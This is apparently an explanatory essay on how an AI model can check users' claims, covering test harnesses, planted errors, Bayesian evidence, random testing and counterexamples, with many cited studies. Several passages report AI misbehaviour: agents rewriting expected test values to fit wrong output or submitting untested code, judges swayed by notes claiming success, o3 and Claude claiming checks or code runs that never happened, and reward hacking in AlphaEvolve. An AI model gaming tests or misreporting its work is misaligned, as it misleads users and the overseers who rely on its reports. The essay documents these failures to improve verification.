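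Other judges stopped checking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. With no note about whether the work was complete, the judge used its tools 30 times, found the real table and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, the judge used its tools 11 times, never examined the real table and rated the work 95% complete.

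Users usually argue in their notes that the claim is true, so the most relevant results are for notes claiming success. Such notes led judges to reverse 5% to 36% of correct "fail" verdicts, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for a set of software repairs that came with passing tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that a passing test is hard for judges to dismiss, though they also suggest that the models may have seen that dataset in training. If they are right about the tests, a confidently written README next to a script that prints "passed" could be especially misleading.

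The notes had the most effect in the judge's instructions or in a final user message, and about half as much in the middle of the record of the agent's work. Text in a user's files may therefore have less effect too, but the experiment did not test notes there.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier reviews prevents helpful changes as well as harmful ones. For Sonnet, a one-line warning cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but notes then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. An assistant checking a user's claim can run its test and record the result before reading the notes. It can then check them for anything the test missed, such as a required setting, and rerun the test if necessary.

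### What each defence costs

The table lists the main defences from weakest to strongest:

| Defence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the harness | Ignored errors, loose tolerances, fixed seeds | Subtle faults such as reused memory | Minutes |
| Compare the result with a known limit | Impossible speeds or file sizes | Smaller false gains | One calculation |
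| Swap in a useless method | A harness that passes almost anything | Cheating inside the method | One or two runs |
| Put fresh inputs into the user's harness | Stored answers, easy instances | Faults in the comparison, access to the answers | A few lines of code and several runs |
| Rebuild the harness and use fresh instances | Most of the above | The assistant's own mistakes | Minutes for factoring, perhaps days for a long experiment |

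Reading code works best with a specific question. Jeffries prompted coding agents to find every place where a program turns a result into text and to compare the text with what the code did. The agents found both faults still active in the archive's software, which Jeffries already knew about when writing the prompt, and 12 more that Jeffries had not listed. Lange and colleagues also had language models judge kernels by reading them. Even with carefully tuned prompts, the models were right only 73% to 82% of the time, on sets where guessing would score about 50%. Reading was still useful for choosing which kernels to run, because compiling a kernel for a real test took at least a minute.

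Some of the reading can be automated. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to scan each program for functions that could inspect or alter the evaluator, and to check that the code around the editable part has not changed. It also recommends testing the winning programs on data held back until the end, because a program can pass both checks and still exploit the scoring.

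To rebuild the harness, the assistant writes its own code to generate instances and check answers, working from the wording it agreed with the user. It keeps the user's method in a separate sandbox. For the factoring script, this takes about 20 lines. For the blood tests, fresh instances would require new patients, so the assistant can rebuild the analysis but can't replace the data.

If the method passes the user's script but fails in the new harness, the assistant can move parts of the script into the harness one at a time, first the user's numbers and then the user's pass rule. The part that turns the failure into a pass is responsible for the different results.

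## Errors in the assistant's own checking code

An assistant that rebuilds a test harness removes the user's mistakes but can add its own. A mistake in the checking code may falsely confirm or falsely refute the user's claim, and either error is easy to miss because the program still runs and prints a result.

### How a faulty check confirms a false claim

Suppose a user claims that a car averages 50 km/h if it drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns at 60. If the assistant's check calculates (40 + 60) / 2, it repeats the user's mistake, so it gets 50 and the claim passes. If the town is 120 km away, the car takes three hours to get there and two to get back. It covers 240 km in five hours, so it averages 48 km/h.

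An assistant is more likely to repeat a mistake if it reads the user's code before writing the test. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that language models' tests detected significantly fewer faults when the models wrote them after faulty code than when they wrote them independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests models wrote from faulty code were useful, meaning they failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. More reasoning doesn't seem to protect against this problem, because models that reason before answering tended to write more tests that confirmed the fault when given faulty code, though they also tended to write more useful tests when given repaired code.

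*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a faulty function that reports two matching pieces of text as different. A model that saw this function wrote a test that required the answer "false", while the test generated from the correct function required "true".

A check can also pass because it covers only easy cases. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited the tests in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level programming problems. One problem asks for part of the equation for an electron in a hydrogen atom. All three tests set the electron's wavefunction to zero, which also made the main physical term zero, so a program that left out the physics passed.

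Some checks don't compare the result with anything. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that coding agents' test files contain many more statements that print a value than assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A printed value is useful only if the assistant then compares it with the right answer. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed 14.63% of agents' assertions as weak, for example because they only checked that a result existed or had the right type. Agents were not dramatically worse than human programmers in this respect.

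An assertion may also be weaker than it looks. One SciCode test should have accepted any energy within 2 units of the reference value:

```
np.abs(energy - energy_ref < 2)
```

One parenthesis is in the wrong place, so the code tests only whether the energy is less than 2 units above the reference. Any energy below the reference would pass, however far below it is.

### What went wrong in 249 failed runs

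The most detailed evidence on how agents' own checks fail comes from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. It divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 programming tasks of this kind, with five attempts at each. The models first worked without running code. Six of them then repeated the tasks as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting.

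The agents made 1,020 runs in two set-ups, a minimal one called SimpleAgent and a general framework called OpenHands. In 94 runs the agent submitted nothing, almost always because it had used up its token budget. Hamdi and colleagues compared the 926 submissions with reference programs, and 249 failed. The agents had done some checking of their own in all 249.

The researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs and drew up six categories of failure, and language models then classified all 249. A run could belong to several categories:

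| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share of 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that its equations were right |
| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected results |
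| Agent changed the test or explained away the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version untested |
| Assertions too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

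The top two problems occurred together in 137 runs. An agent would typically try a few simple shapes and confirm that the results had properties that any correct program's results must have, but many incorrect programs give results with those properties too.

These percentages are approximate. Three models classified each run, and in 145 cases their classifications differed in at least one category, so a fourth model was used to settle them. Hamdi and colleagues didn't classify the successful runs, where weak tests may also have been common even though the agent got the program right.

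SimpleAgent's rules allowed some of these failures. An agent could submit once the last program it ran had finished without an error, even if that program contained no assertions. The rules also didn't require the agent to submit the same code it had tested. Agents submitted an untested change in 15 runs, 14 of them in SimpleAgent.

### Separate coders and testers

In a separate part of the study, the models wrote tests without running them. To succeed, a test had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. The best programmer was not the best tester:

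| Model | Tests that succeeded | Programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

The two columns use different scoring, so only the order of the models matters. On two versions of a plate-bending task, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all ten attempts, but none of its tests for those tasks succeeded.

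Hamdi and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder writes the program, and the tester receives the specification and a compiled copy. The tester can run the program but can't see the source code. It writes its own tests, reruns them on each new version and sends the coder written feedback. Only the tester can approve the final version. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of runs produced a correct program, the highest rate in the study. With the roles reversed, 88.2% did.

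In one run, Fable's first program for a rubber-like material agreed with an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹, but that solution describes a material that deforms evenly throughout. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of 15 tests. Astra later shifted the whole boundary by a fixed amount, which should move every point inside by the same amount, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the problem to an incorrect derivative. Its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

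The trial was exploratory, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. Neither Astra nor Fable was also run as a single agent, so some of the gain over the scores in the table may come from being able to run code. The tester approved a wrong program in 16 of the 170 runs. Still, runs with Astra as coder cost about 77 cents each, which is cheap enough to use the method on a claim that matters.

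### How a faulty check refutes a true claim

The claim about the car would be true if the user meant that it drove for an hour at each speed. An assistant that assumed equal distances would then reject a correct statement because it had misread the definition.

SciCode's tests contained many problems of this kind. Hu and colleagues found 263 defects in its 65 test problems, and 192 of them could cause a correct program to fail. About 78% of those 192 were recognisable only to someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. The table gives some of the causes, with small illustrations for the first two:

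| Cause | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Standard deviation can divide by n or by n − 1 | For 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9 the results are 2 and 2.14 |
| Units | Entropy can be in bits or nats | A fair coin has 1 bit, or 0.69 nats |
| Direction | The displacement could run from particle i to j or from j to i | A pressure of 8.851 becomes −8.851 |
| Misread parameter | A random-number function needed an average waiting time, not a rate | Waiting times are wrong by a factor of about a million |
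| Coarse reference answer | The reference took an energy from a list of trial values | The reference is about 1.0289, but the exact value is 1 |
| Missing software | The test environment lacked a plotting library | Every program for that problem fails, right or wrong |

After the corrections, twelve leading models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Part of that increase came from the corrected tests alone. When Hu and colleagues used them to re-mark GPT-5.5's original answers, the number of steps it passed rose from 160 to 200 out of 287. When the model answered the corrected questions afresh, it passed 273. Some of this second increase may be due to chance differences between attempts, but much of it probably came from stating the conventions in the questions. An assistant can likewise settle conventions with the user before it writes a check. The reviewers all co-wrote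 the paper, so nobody outside the team has checked the audit.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in physics benchmarks. Physicists examined 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault on only 12. On 95 the model was right and the grader was wrong, and on the other 143 the question or the reference answer was defective. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave the model no credit.

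Experts can make mistakes even on problems they wrote. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with answers, from physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong. When the physicists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An assistant that writes reference solutions in a minute or two should expect some of them to be wrong.

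A time-out can also be mistaken for a refutation. It is evidence against a user's claim that a method is fast, but not evidence for or against a claim that the method gives the right answer. In the finite element study, Kimi K3 solved one task in all five attempts without tools, but as an OpenHands agent it ran out of tokens all five times and scored zero. In TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly reached its output limit on a problem that it solved in another run. A harness should therefore record "wrong answer", "crashed" and "ran out of time" as separate results.

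### A worked example: degrees and radians

Suppose a user has found a formula for the sine of an angle of x degrees that needs only ordinary arithmetic:

sin x ≈ 4x(180 − x) / (40,500 − x(180 − x))

The user claims that it is accurate to within 0.002 for every angle from 0 to 180 degrees. This is true, and the formula is not new, since the Indian mathematician Bhaskara I gave it in the seventh century. The assistant writes this check, with three well-known sines as a positive control:

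```
import math

def passes(method, angles):
    return all(abs(method(x) - math.sin(x)) < 0.002 for x in angles)

def user_formula(x):
    return 4*x*(180 - x) / (40500 - x*(180 - x))

known = {30: 0.5, 90: 1.0, 150: 0.5}

print("control:", passes(known.get, known))
print("formula:", passes(user_formula, range(181)))
```

Both lines print `False`. Without the control, the assistant would probably report that the formula is wrong. But the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so a harness that rejects the known values must be faulty. It fails because Python's `math.sin` takes angles in radians, so for x = 30 it returns −0.988, the sine of 30 radians.

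Replacing `math.sin(x)` with `math.sin(math.radians(x))` makes both lines print `True`. The formula's largest error at whole-number angles is about 0.0016.

The choice of control matters. If the assistant had used only the sine of 0, the faulty harness would have passed, because 0 degrees and 0 radians are the same angle. Looking for a factor of 57.3 between the two results would not have revealed the error either, because the sine function received the angle in the wrong unit, so the ratio between the results varies with the angle.

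### Testing the check

A second method can expose a mistake in the first only if it doesn't repeat it. Dividing the car's total distance by its total time is a real alternative to averaging the two speeds, but rewriting the same average in another programming language is not. For the sine formula, the assistant can start from the fact that the cosine of 30 degrees is √3/2 and use the half-angle rule:

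sin 15° = √((1 − √3/2) / 2) ≈ 0.2588

This calculation uses no library function that takes an angle, so it can't contain a mix-up between degrees and radians. The user's formula gives 0.2604, which is within the claimed 0.002.

Two methods can be based on the same misunderstanding even if they share no code, as Kimi K3's program and tests were. The assistant should write the second method from the wording agreed with the user, not from the first program. Even a different model may make the same mistake, as several did on the atmosphere problems.

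#### Planted errors

The assistant can also test its harness by putting deliberate errors into a program that should pass. It might make one change at a time, such as flipping a sign, dropping a term or changing a constant, and confirm that the harness rejects each altered version. These negative controls resemble ordinary mistakes and are harder to catch than random guesses, so they reveal more about the harness.

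In the sine formula, the assistant could change 40,500 to 40,000. At 90 degrees the altered formula gives 1.016 instead of 1, and the harness rejects it. But at 1 degree the error is only about 0.0005, so a harness that tested only angles of 0, 1, 179 and 180 degrees would accept it. In that case, the assistant should add angles from the middle of the range and run everything again.

If an altered version passes, the assistant needs to find out why. Sometimes the change makes no difference to the result, as when it reverses the order of two numbers being added. Otherwise the harness has missed an error it should have caught. Catching every planted error is reassuring but not conclusive, because the assistant can plant only the kinds of error it thinks of. An assistant that doesn't know a formula has two conventions won't plant an error that swaps them.

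#### Looking at the failing case

Before telling a user that their claim is wrong, the assistant should print one failing case, preferably the smallest, and work through it by hand. In the sine example, the first failure is at 1 degree, where the formula gives 0.018 and the harness's expected value is 0.841. A ramp with a slope of one degree is almost flat, so 0.841 can't be right.

The way the two values differ often suggests the cause. If only the sign differs, the two calculations may treat opposite directions as positive. A ratio of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, suggests that one value is in bits and the other in nats. Ansari and colleagues describe a quantum physics problem where two common ways of writing the same model give energies that differ by a factor of four. If the results are formulas, the assistant should compare their values at several random inputs, since equal formulas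 can look different.

An assistant that rechecks its code only when a claim fails can discover that a faulty check rejected a true claim, but it will miss any false claim that passed. An assistant inclined to please the user may also keep adjusting the check until the claim passes, much as agents in 12.0% of the failed finite element runs changed a test or explained away its result.

The assistant should change a check only for a reason that would hold regardless of what the user's method returned. Valid reasons include a failed positive control, a library's documentation, or a definition that the user agreed to before the run. The fact that the new version matches the user's answer is not a valid reason. After any change, the assistant should rerun everything, including the planted errors.

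If the disagreement remains, the failing case is also the clearest thing to show the user. Someone who believes the car averaged 50 km/h may not want to read the test code, but they can check that 240 km in five hours is 48 km/h.

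## How much a passed or failed check shows

Even a carefully tested harness will sometimes pass a false claim or fail a true one, so the assistant has to decide how far a result should change its estimate. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the check's result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

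Suppose a user claims that a program finds the shortest route through any list of towns, and the assistant gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. The assistant's check passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 95 of those would pass, while 900 would be false and 180 of those would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that the claim is true to 95 in 275, or about 35%. Of the 725 programs that fail, 5 would be correct, so a failure lowers the chance to about 0.7%. In terms of likelihood ratios, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16.

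If a result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the claim is true don't change. Successfully factoring a 40-bit number barely changes them.

True claims pass at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most 1 divided by the rate at which false claims pass. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 1,881, so a single check can do it only if it passes at most one in 1,881 false claims.

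### How reliable agents' own checks are

Checks that agents design for themselves can be far weaker. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 89 command-line tasks, such as completing an unfinished proof and compiling it. The agents' basic instructions did not tell them to test their work. Each agent tried every task three times. Three language models read the record of each attempt, found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the checks the agent ran next. The researchers then replayed each attempt up to that point and ran the official tests on the solution.

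On average, the agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions. When a check signalled an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The table shows four of the agents, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Correct before checking | Correct solutions that passed | Wrong solutions not caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Correct after a pass |
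|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 92.6% | 30.3% | 3.1 | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 91.5% | 51.1% | 1.8 | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 91.5% | 50.4% | 1.8 | 64.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 89.8% | 42.2% | 2.1 | 67.3% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 90.3% | 38.6% | 2.3 | 51.5% |

Passing the check was stronger evidence that a solution was right when it came from the small Qwen model than when it came from GPT-5.5, because a smaller share of Qwen's wrong solutions passed. Qwen's passing solutions were still right less than half as often as GPT-5.5's, because so few of Qwen's solutions were right to begin with. GPT-5.5 probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

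These rates are approximate because the three judging models were right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 attempts that people had also labelled. The rates also include narrow checks, such as confirming that an output file exists, so some of the passes were unlikely to show much.

If an assistant's checks of users' claims were as good as the average in the table, a pass would multiply the odds by 90.25 / 38.57, or about 2.3. A failure would divide them by about 6:

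| Chance before the check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 21% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 70% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 59% |

So a claimed breakthrough that had a 1% chance of being true before the check would still be almost certainly false after passing it. A claim that started at 90% would still be more likely true than false after failing, so the assistant should first look for errors in its own code.

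This is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues studied agents checking their own work. An assistant may do better at checking a user's claim, since it is less likely to share the misunderstanding behind it. It may also do worse, because a false claim that someone has refined with a chatbot for weeks has already passed the easy checks.

Each additional pass multiplies the odds again only if the checks are independent, meaning that a false claim that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. Rerunning the same faulty script would add no evidence after the first run. If nine independent passes each multiplied the odds by 2.3, they would raise the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 95%.

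### When random tests limit the error

Suppose a user claims that their formula gives the correct day of the week for every date from 2000 to 2399. The assistant tests 300 random dates, and all of them pass. If the formula were wrong for 1% of dates or more, all 300 would pass at most 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So the assistant can say with 95% confidence that the formula fails on fewer than 1% of dates. This is an example of the rule of three. If n random tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

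The rule gives an upper limit on how often the formula fails, but the user claimed that it never fails. A formula that is wrong only on 29 February fails on 97 of the 146,097 dates, or about one in 1,500, and has an 82% chance of passing all 300 tests. Here the assistant can settle the claim by testing every date, which takes less than a second.

The rule also applies only to the range the random cases came from. An assistant can't choose at random from all whole numbers with equal chances, so passing 300 random cases below a million shows nothing definite about larger numbers.

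Some claims have a structure that makes a random test much stronger. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed matrix product, AB = C, without multiplying the matrices. The assistant picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr. Suppose a user claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [20 21; 43 50].

The top row of the true product AB is 19 and 22, but C has 20 and 21, so C is wrong. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) and Cr both equal (41, 93) because 19 + 22 = 20 + 21, so the test misses the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) starts with 19 and Cr starts with 20, so the test catches it.

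An assistant can test a user's claim that AB = C by choosing a random column r of 0s and 1s and checking whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong C passes each round with a probability of at most one half, however it was chosen, because at least one entry of AB − C isn't zero. Switching the matching entry of r between 0 and 1 changes an entry of (AB − C)r by that amount, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. Twenty rounds with fresh random columns reduce the chance of a false confirmation to less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while the standard way of multiplying the matrices takes a billion. If the user claims to have a new multiplication algorithm, passing these checks confirms only the products that the assistant tested.

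The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that a false polynomial identity passes a random test. If two different polynomials have total degree at most d, and each input is chosen at random from a set of N numbers, the polynomials agree with probability at most d/N. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture depends on such an identity, that a certain determinant equals −2 everywhere. Terence Tao pointed out on his blog, What's new, that the determinant of a map of this kind could have degree as high as 18. The assistant can choose three whole-number coordinates at random from 1 to a billion and compute the determinant there exactly. If the identity were false, the result would be −2 with probability at most 18 in a billion.

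A test this strong can overcome a very low starting estimate. If an assistant put the odds that the identity is true at 1 to 1,000,000, a pass at one random point could raise them to about 55 to 1, provided the assistant's code was correct. Random sampling is much weaker for claims without this structure, such as the claim that the same map reaches every point.

Checking a few cases can sometimes prove a claim. The sum of the first n cubes is a polynomial in n of degree 4, and so is (n(n + 1)/2)². Two different polynomials of degree 4 or less can agree at no more than four values of n. These two agree at five values, n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where both give 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100, so they are equal for every n. The argument works only if the assistant gets the degree from somewhere other than the cases it tested.

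All these limits assume that the test harness works. If there is a 1% chance that a bug makes it pass everything, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 100, however many rounds the assistant runs. A pass could then raise the probability of a claim from 1% to at most about 50%. Once the chance of a lucky pass is below one in a million, negative controls and a second implementation are a better use of time than more random inputs.

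### Patterns that fail late

In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. When n is 10, for example, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). The pattern holds up to n = 906,150,256 and fails at the next number, so an assistant that tested the first 100 million cases would have found no exceptions.

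Random testing would probably have missed the failure too. Most numbers from 906,150,257 to 906,488,079 break the pattern, but that range contains less than 0.04% of the numbers up to 906,488,079. A random sample of 300 numbers up to that point would have about a 90% chance of missing the range entirely.

The Mertens conjecture held up even longer. Each whole number gets a score of 0 if it is divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise 1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of the scores up to x. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026) recounts that Franz Mertens calculated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that it always stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. Von Sterneck calculated selected values up to five million and proposed limits half as large for x above 200, but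 this stricter version fails near 7.76 billion.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved Mertens' own version of the conjecture, that |M(x)| < √x for all x > 1, in 1985 without finding a counterexample, and nobody has found one since. In *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016), Hurst computed every value up to 10¹⁶ and found no violation, but proved that M(x)/√x goes above 1.826 and below −1.837 at larger x. In 2026, Hurst spent 34.6 days computing M(10²⁵). The result, −258,560,632,948, is only about 8% of the way to the limit.

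Extrapolating from the computed values also gave a poor estimate of where the conjecture would first fail. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune used this method to estimate that the first violation would come near exp(5.15 × 10²³). Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that it comes before exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), so the estimated exponent was at least 26,000 times too large. Even their bound has about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits, so no one could test every number up to it.

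If a harness records how close each case came to failing, passing results can sometimes warn of a later failure. *On the Smallest Counterexample to the Log-Concavity of the D'Arcais Polynomials* (2026) concerns a ratio that would have to stay at 1 or above for a supposed property of certain polynomials to hold. The ratio is about 1.20 at n = 73,513,440 and 1.03 at about 3.4 trillion, and a heuristic calculation puts the first failure at 65,214,507,758,400. A harness that printed only "pass" would not have shown that decline. The calculation used superabundant numbers, which have unusually large sums of divisors for their size, because the ratio was likely to be lowest there. A random sample would contain very few of them.

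A failure can also be too small to notice. The area under the curve sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. David and Jonathan Borwein studied what happens when the curve is multiplied by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then by sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on through the odd numbers. The area remains exactly π/2 up to and including the factor with 13. With the factor for 15, it drops by about 0.00000000002, so a check that rounds to ten decimal places would still pass. The theory shows that the area stays the same as long as 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … is no more than 1, and adding 1/15 takes the sum from about 0.955 to 1.022.

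Some false patterns hold for more than a million cases before failing. These examples are famous partly because they are unusual, so we can't use them to estimate how often a pattern that holds for that long is false. Many false claims fail almost immediately. For example, the claim that n³ − n is always divisible by 24 fails at n = 2. Testing small cases is therefore a good start, but even billions of passes don't prove a pattern if no theory explains why it should continue.

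### Keeping only the passes

The likelihood ratio depends on how the assistant chose which result to report. Suppose a check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A single pass has a ratio of 18. If the assistant instead runs 20 independent versions of the check and reports only that at least one passed, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because most false claims also pass at least once.

The full results might even be evidence against the claim. If one version passed and 19 failed, a false claim would be far more likely than a true one to produce those results. The single pass would look like support only because nobody mentioned the failures.

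Selection also undermines the rule of three. Someone whose method fails 1% of the time might treat each failure as a glitch, make a change that doesn't affect the failure rate, and start counting again. They will reach 300 passes in a row after about 1,900 tests on average. To use the rule, the assistant has to choose the number of tests beforehand, or at least count every test since the method last changed in a way that could affect the result.

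Users may ask about a result because it looks impressive, even if it arose by chance. If 1,000 people test useless trading rules on past prices and each rule has a 5% chance of looking profitable, about 50 people will get an impressive result, and those people are the most likely to ask about it. Recomputing the profit from the same prices will confirm it for all of them. To test whether a rule works, the assistant needs prices that weren't used to choose it, such as those from the following year.

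Many failed attempts don't weaken a result that can prove the point by itself. Kim and Nguyen describe earlier work on the Mertens conjecture in which researchers ran tens of thousands of randomised trials to find one value that makes a certain sum exceed 1. A theorem shows that any such value limits where the first violation of the conjecture lies, however many trials failed before it was found.

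### What a counterexample refutes

One sound counterexample disproves a claim about every case. In Bayes' rule, it has a likelihood ratio of 0, because it could not exist if the claim were true. If a user claims that a method works 95% of the time, some failures are expected, so the assistant has to estimate how often it fails.

A counterexample refutes a claim only if it is sound. In the study by Luo and colleagues, about 13% of GPT-5.5's error signals were false alarms, compared with about 1% of Qwen3.5-9B's, largely because GPT-5.5 had more correct solutions that could be wrongly flagged. A failed check is most likely to be a false alarm when the claim is very likely true. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure of a published theorem, and its check wrongly fails 2% of true statements and catches every false one. After a failure, the odds are still about 20 to 1 that the theorem is true.

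Even a sound counterexample refutes only the claim as stated. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) gives a limit of 0.571√x on the size of the Mertens function M(x) for every x from 2 to 10¹⁶. This is false at x = 5, because M(5) = −2 and 0.571√5 is only about 1.28. But only the starting point is wrong, since the limit holds from 33 to 10¹⁶.

Mertens' conjecture can also be repaired. If the exponent of x is any fixed number above 1/2, such as 0.51, then M(x) never exceeds some constant times that power of x. Hurst notes that this weaker statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Levent Alpöge's 2026 proof of that hypothesis proves it too. Someone who dropped the whole idea when the original conjecture was disproved in 1985 would have given up on this true statement as well.

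When a claim fails, the user will often revise it, and the assistant should test the revision as a new claim. Suppose the user says that n² + n + 41 is always prime. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681 = 41 × 41, and for n = 41 it is 1,763 = 41 × 43. The user notices that the value is divisible by 41 whenever n or n + 1 is, and says that it is prime in all other cases. The revised claim fails at n = 44, where the value is 2,021 = 43 × 47.

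There is a good reason for that repair, but the user wrote it to fit the results up to n = 41, so those results can't count as new evidence for it. The next two values, 1,847 for n = 42 and 1,933 for n = 43, are both prime. For n = 44 the formula gives 2,021, which is 43 × 47.

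## Reporting what was and was not checked

An assistant that has tested the formula n² + n + 41 only for n from 0 to 39 can truthfully report that all 40 values are prime. If it writes "verified" instead, the user will probably think the formula always gives primes. An assistant can also report a test it never ran, which needs a different remedy.

### Checks that never ran

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for this in the conversations tested, but it often claimed to have run code. In one case it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large random prime, and the model gave a number it claimed to have tested with a program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed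 this out, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake and claimed it no longer had the original.

Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that OpenAI's software removed the model's reasoning from the conversation after each answer. If a user then asked how the model had got a number, the model no longer had access to that reasoning and might invent a plausible account.

The software around a model can also cause it to report results from tools that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 mostly older models that used simulated tools for tasks such as weather forecasts and medical records. A model was supposed to request a tool, wait for the result and then answer. But if it wrote the request and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool. Depending on the model, 0%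 to 42.5% of cases included reported tool results when no tool had run. Those rates apply only to this software, which made the mistake unusually easy.

People reading the answers often missed the problem. Three annotators judged 100 of the runs, and Gurram compared their majority verdicts with the results of a program that recomputed the right answers. The verdicts and results differed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could check. In eight of those 18, the agent had run nothing but described a plausible result. The annotators had only a short description of each task to go by, so they were in much the same position as a user who sees only the assistant's message.

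An expert can catch false reports of checking, but it takes time. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only written instructions. Claude repeatedly reported that it had verified results it had not checked. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler approximation, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. It also produced a graph with a convincing uncertainty band, but Schwartz discovered that Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, and had then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

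By then Claude had stopped finding errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check. The most serious mistake was still in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz, a Harvard professor who specialises in the subject, needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude could correct it once told where to look.

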